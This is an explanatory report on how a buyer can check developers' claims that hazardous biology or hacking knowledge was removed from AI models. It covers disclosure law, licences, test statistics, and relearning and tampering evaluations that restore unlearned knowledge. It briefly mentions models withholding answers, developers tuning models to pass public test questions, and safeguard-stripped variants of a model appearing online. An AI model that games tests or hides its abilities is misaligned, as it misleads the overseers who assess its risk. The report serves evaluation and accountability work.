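| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Yes | CBRN, chiefly biosecurity | Filters reused from GPT-4o, workings not described; some biology data halved | Below "High", even after hostile fine-tuning; no unfiltered twin | OpenAI's own advisory group; outside experts commented on the test method |
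| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Yes | Cyberattacks | Security data removed from mid-training and reinforcement learning | 81% of exploit tasks solved, against 90.5% without the removal | Nobody outside Moonshot at launch |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | Not specifically | Child sexual abuse material, personal data, unspecified "safety" | Automated filters, few details | CBRN knowledge "low", no score | Google |
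| *Deep Ignorance* models (O'Brien and colleagues) | Yes | The biology that WMDP tests | Word list and classifier, described step by step | WMDP scores with and without filtering | The researchers; the models are public, so others can repeat the tests |

Some releases give a buyer nothing to put in such a table. One is Kimi K3, which matters to anyone who uses K3.1 Pro because Moonshot built the newer model on it. NVIDIA offers K3 through its own website, and its own card for the model lists the size, collection and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed". NVIDIA explains that Moonshot's original card does not disclose the pretraining datasets or how the company collected them. A buyer can't conclude from this that Moonshot left K3's data unfiltered, since a developer may say nothing about filtering because it did none or because it prefers not to tell people what to look for.

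### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) has measured what developers disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each covering a particular piece of information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the paper behind the latest edition, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data and computing, and about how people use their models after release and the effects of that use.

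Some of the fall probably comes from changes to the index. CRFM made several indicators harder to satisfy, and it scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. The finding that matters to a buyer, that companies say little about their data, does not depend on the comparison with 2024.

The scoring shows how specific a disclosure must be for an outsider to use it. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* gave Amazon no credit for disclosing its sources of licensed data, because Amazon had mentioned an agreement with The New York Times without making clear whether that was its only source. By the same standard, a statement that a developer filtered "harmful content" would hardly count as adequate disclosure.

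A developer earns points by publishing information, and the scorers don't check it against the training data. A buyer can infer from a high score that the developer has committed itself to many definite statements, any of which could be false.

### Disclosure law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. It also applies to companies outside Europe that offer their models there. Developers have to disclose different information depending on who requests it.

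The developer must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. An annex to the Act lists what the documentation must contain, including where the training data came from and how the developer curated it. The annex gives cleaning and filtering as examples of curation. The developer must also inform "downstream providers", firms that build the model into their own AI systems, which may include a company that sets up an assistant for its own staff. A shorter annex lists what these providers must receive, including the origin of the data and the "curation methodologies".

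A developer that filtered out weapons material would therefore have good reason to mention the filtering to both. But neither annex requires a measure of the filter's accuracy or a test of whether the finished model lacks the knowledge.

The public gets a summary of the training content. The Commission published a template for this summary in July 2025. Most of it covers sources: public datasets, licensed data, text collected from websites, data from users and synthetic data. A later part covers how the developer avoided or removed content that is illegal under EU law. Most of the material a biosecurity filter catches is legal, because it consists of published papers and textbooks. A developer could therefore complete the whole template correctly without saying whether it had filtered out virology.

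If a model's licence is free and open-source and its weights are public, the developer doesn't have to prepare the documentation for the AI Office or for downstream providers, but it still has to publish the summary of its training data. The legislators explained in the preamble that releasing a model does not necessarily reveal much about the data used to train it, which is the same problem the buyer faces.

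The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The licence must also be truly open, and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that restrict use above a certain scale or require a separate commercial agreement for some uses.

By that reading, two prominent licences probably don't qualify for the exemption. Moonshot AI requires companies that sell access to models and take in more than $20 million over twelve months, counting their affiliates, to sign a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially. Amazon's licence for Ergo has a similar rule with the same threshold, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German trade press report. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no such rule. The exemption can therefore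 leave buyers of the most freely licensed models with the weakest legal claim to information, unless the model is large enough to count as a systemic risk.

For models with systemic risk, the developer must also assess and reduce dangers such as help with CBRN weapons. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists filtering training data as one possible measure, and developers that sign the code describe their measures in a report to the AI Office. The most useful account of a filter may therefore be in a report that the buyer can't read.

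Compliance with the public summary requirement has been uneven. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin scores the summaries it can find. According to AIAL's *Nova 2 Lite*, Amazon released this closed model on 2 December 2025 and last updated its summary on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The lab scored the summary at 88% for transparency and 84% for usefulness. In another entry, *Amazon Nova 2*, which has the same release date and links to the same model card, the lab reports that it could not find a summary. Amazon may have published the summary only as enforcement approached, but the entries don't establish when it first appeared.

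Researchers who studied a wider group of summaries are more critical. In *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, published by Tech Policy Press, they write that companies might be trying to comply while revealing as little of value as possible. They want the AI Office to prepare to act against blatant breaches, above all by the largest companies.

### Disclosure law in California

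California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires disclosures closer to what the buyer needs to know. A developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a high-level summary of the training data on its website, including whether it cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the datasets, and why. On a natural reading, a developer that removed weapons material must mention that in the summary.

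The law requires only a high-level summary. "We filtered our data to improve quality and safety" would arguably be enough, and it would be true even if the filter removed almost nothing. The law also sets no penalty of its own, so anyone enforcing it would have to rely on other statutes.

Many companies will receive this information second-hand. DataRobot, a software company that offers other developers' models to its customers, lists links in its *AI Policy* to each supplier's technical documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary and safety documents. For Anthropic, the links for the technical documentation and for the data summary partly lead to the same page. The list saves customers some searching, but all the information still comes from the original developer.

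### What the licences promise

A company that downloads a model for free usually has no contract with the developer apart from the licence. Under the licence for Kimi K3, Moonshot AI provides the software "as is", without a warranty of any kind, and accepts no liability for any claim or damage, whether in contract, in tort (the law of civil wrongs) or otherwise.

The licence's definition of "software" is unusually wide, covering the weights, the code and the "associated documentation". On this wording, Moonshot disclaims any warranty for both the model and the documents that describe it. If K3's model card included a statement that the training data contained no weapons material, that statement would also have no warranty.

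The Apache licence for gpt-oss has a similar disclaimer, which applies unless the law requires otherwise. It also allows anyone who redistributes the software to offer their own warranty and charge for it. A hosting company could in principle sell the laboratory company a guarantee that gpt-oss lacks certain knowledge. But the host is also a downstream deployer, with the same weights and model card as the laboratory company, so it would be guaranteeing something it could not check.

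KIberblick reports that Amazon did not intend, design or test Ergo for uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants. Under Amazon's terms, anyone who builds such a system bears the risk alone. Customers in Europe contract with an Amazon company in Luxembourg, but the licence doesn't state which country's law applies or which courts have jurisdiction, so the parties to a dispute could first have to settle where to hold it.

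The same licence could also hinder verification. It prohibits using Ergo to reconstruct its training data or deliberately circumventing its safeguards. Trying to make a model repeat certain documents is one direct way to find out whether it learned from them, and removing a refusal is one way to find out whether it hides knowledge. A cautious buyer would want Amazon's written permission before doing either. People who intend harm are less likely to seek permission. The day after the release, KIberblick found variants of Ergo on Hugging Face with their safeguards bypassed.

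### When a statement is false

A developer that knowingly lied about its training data could face a claim even if it licensed the model "as is", because many legal systems don't let a company exclude liability for its own fraud. German law, for example, doesn't allow anyone to exclude liability for intentional wrongdoing in advance. The buyer would typically have to show that the developer's statement was false, that the developer knew it, and that the buyer relied on it and suffered a loss. Falsity is likely to be the hardest of these to prove, because the evidence is in training records that the developer holds.

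Public authorities have better tools than customers do, because a regulator such as the US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims without any customer having to prove a loss. In December 2024 the Commission announced a case against IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software. The company had advertised that it trained its software on millions of faces, but according to the Commission, it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. IntelliVision settled and agreed not to misrepresent its software's accuracy or its performance across different groups. The case did not concern weapons, but it shows that a regulator can investigate a claim about training data and treat a false one as deception.

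California has gone further for the most advanced models. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of frontier models may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. The law counts expert-level help with CBRN weapons as a catastrophic risk if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A knowingly false claim to have filtered out weapons material would seem to be a clear violation. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer whose filter worked less well than it believed would probably not be liable. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which leaves out smaller models such as gpt-oss.

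In the EU, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include giving incorrect or misleading information in answer to a formal request. This ground covers a false statement in a model card only if the Commission asks about it and the developer repeats it in its answer.

Europe's new rules on defective products will give the laboratory company little help. They cover software, including AI, that comes onto the market after 9 December 2026, and a manufacturer can't exclude them by contract. But only individuals can claim under them, for example for injury or damage to private property. A business that bought a model that falls short of the developer's promises has to rely on its contract. If the business builds the model into a product that hurts someone, that person may sue the business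 first.

All of these remedies depend on a statement specific enough to be proven false. "We took steps to reduce harmful content" is nearly impossible to disprove. "We removed every document with two or more terms from this list, and the model scores at chance on WMDP biology" contains two claims, and the buyer can test the second without help. A developer worried about lawsuits has reason to publish the vaguer kind of statement, and no law described here requires it to be more specific.

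### Contract clauses for buyers who pay

A paying customer can ask for more than the standard licence offers. The European Commission has published model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI, last updated in 2025. They require the supplier to hand over documentation, cooperate with audits and apply proper governance to its training data, including how the data was prepared and cleaned. The clauses are voluntary and follow the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which mostly address the risk that data is biased or unrepresentative. They do not specifically cover hazardous knowledge, though a buyer could add a term that does.

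In December 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies that when they buy language models, they must obtain documents including an acceptable-use policy and a model, system or data card. The aim was to check that models are truthful and politically neutral, so vendors can meet the requirement with a card that doesn't mention hazardous data. Still, agencies now have a reason to collect the cards and a contract to attach them to.

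A developer can revise a model card on its website at any time. If the buyer and the developer make a dated copy of the card part of their contract, and the developer warrants that it is accurate, then a false statement in it is a breach, and the buyer no longer has to prove that anyone lied. The contract can also specify the buyer's remedy, such as a refund or the right to cancel.

Few buyers can obtain such a clause, though a ministry or a large bank might. The laboratory company downloaded its model for free, so it has no purchase to negotiate and may have nobody to negotiate with. If it rents the model from a host instead, its contract is with a party that never saw the training data.

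### How far to rely on documents

These documents are hard to rely on because the developer writes them, chooses the tests and decides which results to publish. The reviewers at Stanford and in Dublin who score them assess what a company discloses and have no access to the data. Even an honest model card can mislead, because the developer may believe that a filter worked when it did not. This could easily have happened with the classifier that Anthropic tested on invented documents.

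The documents are still useful. Without Moonshot's announcement, nobody outside the company would know how little removing hacking data changed. Developers have little reason to invent results that make their safety measures look weak, so readers can trust those results more than favourable ones.

A written statement also gives later investigators something to test. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, the newspaper's lawyers were able to search OpenAI's training data on computers the company provided. Ordinary customers don't get that access, and the newspaper got it only by suing. A court or regulator with the same access could check a specific filtering claim against the data, but it could not check a vague one or hold a developer to a claim it never made.

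Documents therefore deserve most weight when they are specific, when the developer would face consequences for an error, and when the buyer can test some of what they contain. The laboratory company's single sentence is not specific, and the developer would probably face no consequences if it were wrong. The company can save a dated copy of the card and send the developer the questions from the table. A detailed reply would improve its position a good deal. Without one, the company can still test the model itself.

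## What questions and answers alone can show

The laboratory company has a model and a single sentence about its training. If the developer doesn't answer the company's questions, the company can still question the model. Even a customer who rents the model from a host can run this kind of black-box test. The main difficulty is deciding how strongly a long run of wrong answers suggests that the model lacks hazardous knowledge.

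### How a buyer would run a test

The company first has to choose questions that match the developer's claim. It shouldn't write its own, so for biological weapons it would probably use the biology part of WMDP, which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions. It sends every question to the model in the same format and calculates the share of correct answers.

A multiple-choice test should count refusals separately from wrong answers. Otherwise, a model that refused every question would score zero, and a careless reader could mistake that for complete ignorance. A model that knew nothing and guessed among four options would get about 25% right, so a score well below that usually has some cause other than ignorance.

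The company then compares the score with the score expected from guessing and with that of a similar model trained on unfiltered data. It needs both comparisons because a small model may score near chance on virology if it is poor at every science subject, in which case the low score is no evidence of filtering.

### When the model gets nothing right

Suppose the company uses open questions, where lucky guesses are rare. It draws 300 of them at random from a larger collection, and the model answers none correctly. Let *r* be the share of the whole collection that the model would get right. The chance that it fails on all *n* questions drawn is about

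(1 − *r*)^*n*.

By convention, testers rule out any value of *r* that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't rule out is the one that makes this chance exactly 0.05, so the 95% upper bound is

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For *n* questions, the bound is approximately 3/*n*, which gives 10% for 30 questions, 1% for 300 and 0.1% for 3,000.

The bound covers only questions like those asked. A result from English questions about influenza is no evidence about anthrax, and only weak evidence about influenza in Russian. The formula also assumes perfect marking. If the marker overlooks one correct answer in five, the bound for 300 questions rises from 1% to about 1.2%, which is tolerable. A more serious assumption, which also applies to multiple-choice scores, is that the model answers correctly whenever it can.

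Even a true accuracy of 1% is ambiguous. The model may reliably answer one question in a hundred, or it may have a 1% chance of answering each question correctly. In the second case, someone who asked the same question 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one correct answer, if the attempts were independent, but would still have to recognise it among the wrong ones.

### When the model scores slightly above chance

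Multiple-choice questions need different arithmetic because guessing earns marks. Solved for the known share *k*, the earlier formula for the expected score *p* becomes

*k* = (*p* − 0.25)/0.75.

Suppose the model scores 27% on the 1,273 biology questions. The formula gives a known share of 2.7%, or about 34 questions. But luck can shift a score on a test of this length by up to 2.4 percentage points either way (at the 95% level), so the underlying score could be anywhere from 24.6% to 29.4%. The known share could therefore be anything from zero to about 6%, or about 75 questions.

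The company can't do much to narrow the range. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions, more than 5,000, and experts would have to write and check every one. The range also applies only to questions like WMDP's, as the bound for open questions does.

The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, but real models can often rule out some of the options. A model that could always eliminate two wrong options out of four would score 50% without being sure of any answer, and the formula would imply that it knew a third of the answers.

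### Guessing from the options

A model can also eliminate options without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option answers 46% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. The formula above would estimate that a model using this rule knows 28% of the answers, even if it knew none.

To reduce the problem, O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models the options without the questions. The models still picked the right answer 50% to 55% of the time. They could in principle have memorised the answers, because WMDP has been public since March 2024, but the training data for the highest-scoring model, Llama 3.3, reportedly ended in December 2023. O'Brien and colleagues then removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly, leaving a "robust" set of 868.

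The table gives the results for their unfiltered model and the two filtered ones. The last two columns apply the formula for *k* to the scores.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 removed | The robust 868 | Implied known share, all | Implied known share, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 37% | 24% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 20% | 13% |
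| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 22% | 12% |

A buyer who ran the full test on the strongly filtered model would conclude that it knew a fifth of the material. If the buyer used only the robust questions, the estimate for the same model would fall to about an eighth.

Even that is probably too high. A question was removed only if all three models guessed it, so the set still includes some that one or two of them could guess. Without seeing the wording of any question, Llama 3.3 chose correctly on 54.67% of the full set, or about 696 questions. Subtracting the 405 removed questions, all of which it guessed, leaves roughly 291 correct out of 868, or a third. The filtered models scored barely more than this when they were shown the questions. Much of their score above 25% may come from leftover clues, though a model a tenth of Llama 3.3's size is probably worse at using them.

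A different format takes the comparison between options away. The tester shows the model only the question *q* and calculates, for each possible answer *a*, how likely the model finds that text:

(1/|*a*|) log *P*(*a* | *q*),

where |*a*| is the number of tokens in the answer. Dividing by the length stops long answers from losing simply because they are long. The answer with the highest value counts as the model's choice. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with "all of the above" among the options. The remaining 1,076 make up the version on which the filtered models fell to chance level. This version needs the model's probabilities, which a buyer can read when running the weights but which an ordinary chat window doesn't show.

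Benchmarks outside biology have the same weakness. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) produced 2,000 multiple-choice questions from a set of facts about 200 fictitious authors. They chose a model released before these authors were invented, so it could not already know anything about them. After training on questions about some of the authors, the model did significantly better on questions about others. It had presumably learned patterns in the wording of the questions and their wrong answers.

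### What a comparison model adds

Shortcuts distort a comparison between two models much less than they distort a single score, because both models can use them. According to the table, the strong filter removed 46% of the measured knowledge on the full set and 47% on the robust set. A buyer who also had an unfiltered but otherwise identical model could therefore judge the filter's effect fairly well even with a flawed test.

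Comparing the filtered model with its unfiltered twin doesn't eliminate luck. On the robust set, the strongly filtered model scored 8.5 points below the unfiltered one. With 868 questions per model, and treating the two scores as independent, the 95% margin on that difference is about 4.6 points. The gap is real, but it could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 13 points.

The two models' scores on other subjects also matter. A model that falls behind only in the filtered subject is much better evidence for a removal claim than one that falls behind everywhere. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models kept up with the unfiltered one on general knowledge.

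Few buyers have access to a twin model. O'Brien and colleagues published theirs, but a commercial developer would have to train a second model at great expense, or at least repeat part of the training, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The laboratory company would have to compare its model with another developer's model of similar size and general ability. Because the two models learned from different data, a gap in virology might come from a filter, or just from one developer using more scientific papers than the other.

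### Scores that are too low

A tester can underestimate what a model knows by asking badly. O'Brien and colleagues considered whether their filter might have removed exam-like documents along with the biology, leaving the filtered model unused to multiple-choice questions. They trained both the filtered and unfiltered models on nearly 99,000 documents containing such questions, screened with the same word list. Each model gained only about two points on the robust set and the gap between them remained, so lack of practice did not explain it. A tester with only a chat window cannot train the model further, but can put solved examples in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied sixteen examples, the filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one, but they gave more correct answers than models with circuit breaking. The safeguard that looks best in a test without examples may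 therefore owe some of its lead to how the tester asked the questions.

The scoring method can matter even more. In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, a model scored 53.9% on WMDP biology when they counted whichever of the letters A to D it rated most likely as its answer. When they instead checked the text it wrote in reply, it scored 26.3%, close to chance. Both results came from a test that added specially optimised text to the prompt. An employee who types questions and reads the replies would see results closer to the second figure, but the first might still reflect knowledge that was missing from the model's written replies.

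The question format can even change how unlearning methods rank. Feng and colleagues compared an original model with two unlearned versions, using 100 questions from each of WMDP's three subjects and measuring the least extra prompting that brought out the right answer. Both unlearned versions did much worse than the original when they had to produce the correct letter, but the version unlearned with negative preference optimisation tended to succeed more often than the original when it had to write out the answer. A developer could truthfully report whichever format favoured its method. Feng and colleagues want testers to report results across several formats, chosen with the model's eventual users in mind.

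Better questioning narrows this source of error without eliminating it. Models can hold abilities that ordinary testing does not reveal.

### Narrow questions

The test may also cover too little. WMDP's biology questions fall into six topics, most of which mainly concern viruses: virology with possible misuses, reverse genetics, enhanced pandemic pathogens, viral vectors, bioweapons and bioterrorism, and the spread of access to such knowledge. A low score would be weaker evidence that a model lacks knowledge of bacteria or toxins.

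O'Brien and colleagues stress that the questions test factual knowledge and do not directly measure whether a model could help someone cause biological harm. Giving such help may also require interpreting images or operating software tools, and other researchers have built harder tests and exercises for this. A model that knows few of the facts can therefore score low but still give good help once it has found the right papers.

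A further problem arises when the developer and the tester use the same material. O'Brien and colleagues took their filter's word list from documents collected for WMDP and then measured the result with WMDP's questions. This was reasonable for an experiment on whether filtering works at all. But a filter built around a test tends to do better on that test than on the subject in general, so a buyer should prefer questions that the developer didn't have in mind when it built the filter.

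### Tests that supply the answers

When a model answers correctly only after earlier attempts have failed, the tester may have supplied the answer in the prompt. The simplest case is a prompt that contains the relevant paper. A less obvious case arises in some tests of unlearning, where researchers use a program to optimise a string of text for a higher score, then place that string before every question.

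Feng and colleagues worked out how much such a string could hold. Picking one of four options takes two bits of information. An earlier study had achieved nearly 55% on about 1,300 WMDP questions with a string of 100 tokens, and a list of that many correct answers takes

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

The model had a vocabulary of nearly 32,000 tokens, so each token in the string could carry about 15 bits, and 100 tokens could carry about 1,500. In principle, the string was long enough to contain an answer key for every question the model got right.

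This calculation shows only that there was room for an answer key, not that there was one. The earlier researchers had optimised the string on fewer than ten questions, so it is hard to see how it could have picked up the answers to hundreds of others. To test the idea, Feng and colleagues trained a small model on the WMDP questions until it had largely memorised them, then used this model and seven of the questions to produce a string. When they gave the string to the original model, as it was before this training, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

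They take this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge. They may be right, but the original model had never undergone unlearning, so the string could also have brought out things it already knew. Or the string might have made the model better at exploiting clues in the options, which alone can let a good guesser score 50% or more. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, which supports the paper's broader point that the results of such tests are inconclusive.

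The practical danger for a buyer is falsely accusing an honest developer. If the laboratory company hired a tester who extracted correct answers with an elaborate prompt, it might conclude that the developer had lied. Feng and colleagues propose that testers fix a limit on how much information they supply and disclose that limit. A correct, detailed answer to a plain question is better evidence of knowledge than the same answer after pages of optimised text.

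### Whether black-box access is enough

When Google lobbied the European Union over its draft AI Act in 2021, it argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). As far as they could tell from public information, the outside auditors invited by leading developers had mostly worked with black-box access until then.

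They argue first that a model accepts so many possible inputs that testers can try only a tiny fraction and have to guess which ones are relevant. A finite set of questions can reveal a fault, but it can't guarantee that there is none without further assumptions about the model. The formula for 300 wrong answers, for example, depends on the assumptions that the questions were a random sample and that the model was trying to answer correctly.

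Casper and colleagues add that a tester with only a question-and-answer interface can't separate a model from the programs around it. If a buyer tries a model on a host's website and then downloads the weights, the bare model may give answers that the host had screened out. They also warn that a developer who knows the test can change a model's answers to the test cases without correcting the underlying flaw. WMDP is open to this because its questions are public. Access to the weights would let an auditor look for the knowledge inside the model or try to revive it through training. Access to the training data and methods would help the auditor decide where to look.

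In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access to the finished model. They also consider access to the training data, the training procedure, and the architecture without its weights. But the same data, procedure, or architecture can produce models that behave very differently, depending on the developer's other choices. Only the finished model provides direct evidence of how it behaves, and black-box access is the least intrusive way to get that evidence. They compare it to crash-testing a car without being able to inspect each component.

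Question-and-answer testing also lets the developer keep its trade secrets, and an auditor can use the same test on many models and repeat it when a new version comes out. The laboratory company could ask Kimi K3.1 Pro, Ergo and gpt-oss the same questions even if their developers told it nothing.

The case for requiring at least black-box access to verify removal claims is convincing. One of Anthropic's experimental models was trained on filtered data but still scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Testing the finished model revealed this failure, but an auditor who had inspected only the filter and the data could easily have approved it.

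The two papers' positions are more similar than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues consider black-box queries useful, and Cen and Alur say black-box access is not always sufficient. They differ mainly over how much more access auditors should ask for. Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need the whole training pipeline, because an audit that works at scale can't adapt to every detail of every system. Casper and colleagues want access to increase with the level of scrutiny an audit is supposed to provide.

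Whether a black-box audit is sufficient depends on what it is meant to establish. Cen and Alur's main example is a New York City law that requires bias audits of hiring software. The possible harm there comes from the software's decisions, so measuring them makes sense. Cen and Alur write that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That holds, at best, for inputs and conditions like those in the audit. A claim that hazardous knowledge has been removed also covers questions nobody thought to ask and the model's behavior after someone retrains it, so in this case Casper and colleagues argue more convincingly that black-box access is insufficient.

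Cen and Alur's most useful idea for a buyer may be to treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption and the other side bears the burden of proof. If the laboratory company presumed that the model lacks hazardous knowledge and looked for evidence against this, a short test would favour the developer because it would rarely find any. The company could instead presume that the model can answer at least 1% of the questions, and accept the developer's claim only if the results overturn that. The model would then have to fail on 299 random questions in a row. If the company presumed at least 5% instead, 59 failures in a row would be enough, but twenty would be too few in either case. Presuming that the model has the knowledge suits a safety decision better, though it doesn't help if the model is withholding answers.

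### What government testers found in Kimi K3

Few buyers can test a model as thoroughly as a government can. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before its deadline for releasing the weights.

One of their tests was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. Its 41 tasks are based on real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and a model earns partial credit for intermediate stages of an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

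The other test simulated a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. From this, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and provides the initial access. They noted that the simulation was easier than real life in several respects, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

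One success was enough for that conclusion, but with the same effort and slightly worse luck, the testers would have reported no completed attacks. A model that completes the attack one time in ten on average will fail every attempt in a set of ten about 35% of the time.

The zero on ExploitBench needs similar care. For 0 out of 41, the formula gives an upper bound of about 7%, but K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test, which also required a model to make software run code of its choice. The two results are compatible because ExploitBench covers a single program, while Moonshot's tasks involved other software, such as the Linux kernel, and allowed three attempts. As a limit on K3's general ability to write working exploits, 7% would have been too low by a factor of nearly five.

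A test can also be so hard that a score of zero is no evidence that a model is harmless. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on the benchmark CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025. Any of those models' developers could have cited that score as proof that its model was harmless. Irregular found K3 substantially more reliable in long attacks than the open-weight models it had tested before.

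Refusals probably don't explain K3's weaker results in the government tests, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the closed American models to measure the most those models could do, but they limited each attempt on the network to 100 million tokens.

They disclosed that they ran only some of their cyber tests, which they attributed to how K3 was hosted. Their overall estimate of its hacking ability relied on ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. AISI said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that once K3's weights were public, it intended to test the model on the same basis as two other open-weight models, using narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty and simulated networks.

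The assessment also applies to only one version of the model. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot first removed hacking data with K3.1 Pro in October, so July's results for K3 can't show the effect of that change.

The report by UK AISI and CAISI covered only cyber capabilities. It would help a bank decide whether to worry about K3's hacking skills, but the laboratory company would find nothing in it about biological weapons.

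## What access to the weights adds

The tests described so far leave the model unchanged. A buyer with the weights can also train the model further or read its internal activity while it processes a question, and either may reveal knowledge that the model's answers don't show. Anyone can get the weights of an open-weight model, so it makes sense to test a removal claim with the same access. According to Shankar and colleagues, only true forgetting would hold against someone who has the weights.

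### Relearning tests

In a relearning test, the tester briefly trains a model on some of the facts it supposedly lacks, then asks about others. If the model gets those right, it must have had them already. Similarly, suppose someone who claims to have forgotten all their school Spanish takes a few lessons about food. If they can then name furniture, which the lessons never mentioned, they had not forgotten those words.

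Deeb and Roger (2024) built a test on this reasoning in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Earlier researchers had often measured how quickly a model relearned the removed material itself, which doesn't distinguish hidden knowledge from fast learning. Deeb and Roger instead split the facts at random into a training group *T* and a test group *V*. They chose facts that are little help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events.

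Their definition of removal is strict. Let *θ* be the original weights, *U*(*θ*) the weights after unlearning, and *Y* the answer to a question that nobody could work out from general knowledge. Unlearning has removed the answer only if

*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information. If the World Health Organization had started in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should look no different, apart from the usual randomness of training. The score on *V* after training on *T* serves as a practical stand-in for this quantity. A high score means that the information must be there, while a score near chance means that it probably isn't.

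Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on a model with 8 billion parameters, using facts from history, general exam subjects and WMDP. They retrained the unlearned and original models in the same way, then divided the unlearned model's score on *V* by the original's. When unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact, this ratio was at least 88% for every method, which means that most of the supposedly removed information was still in the weights.

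The 88% recovery rate is slightly too high because both scores include lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70%, for example, correcting for guessing on four-option questions would lower the rate to about 81%, which would hardly change the conclusion.

A control supports the reasoning. Deeb and Roger invented names and birthdays, then ran the same training on a model that had not been trained on them before. It scored at most 31% on the test group, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so training on some of the birthdays did little to help it answer questions about the others. They also built a model that they knew still contained the birthdays, because they had not applied unlearning to the layers that stored them. Its accuracy had dropped to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

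The test recovered much less when the model had learned the birthdays in a short fine-tuning run instead of in pretraining. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, and guessing alone would give at least 25%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. A test may therefore be too easy if the developer demonstrates unlearning on facts it has only just taught the model.

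The choice of training text can also change the result of a relearning test. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used the same fictitious authors as Feng and colleagues and made a model unlearn ten of them. They then trained it either on other facts about those ten or on sentences that had the same form as the missing answers but named different authors. The similar sentences consistently restored more of the missing names. In one case, they restored names within a few training steps while the facts restored none even after many, so a tester who chose the training text by subject alone would have wrongly passed the model.

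### Tampering evaluations

Tampering with a model means changing its weights or its internal activity, and relearning is one way to do it. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared several others in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They borrowed the engineering principle that a building should withstand more than its normal load.

Researchers used eight methods to make an 8-billion-parameter model unlearn hazardous biology. This produced 64 versions, to which they added one model published by another group. They then tried to restore the knowledge with five prompt-based methods and six tampering methods. The table gives scores on WMDP's biology questions for the original model and for the best version from four of the unlearning methods.

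| Model | No attack | Strongest prompt attack | Strongest tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

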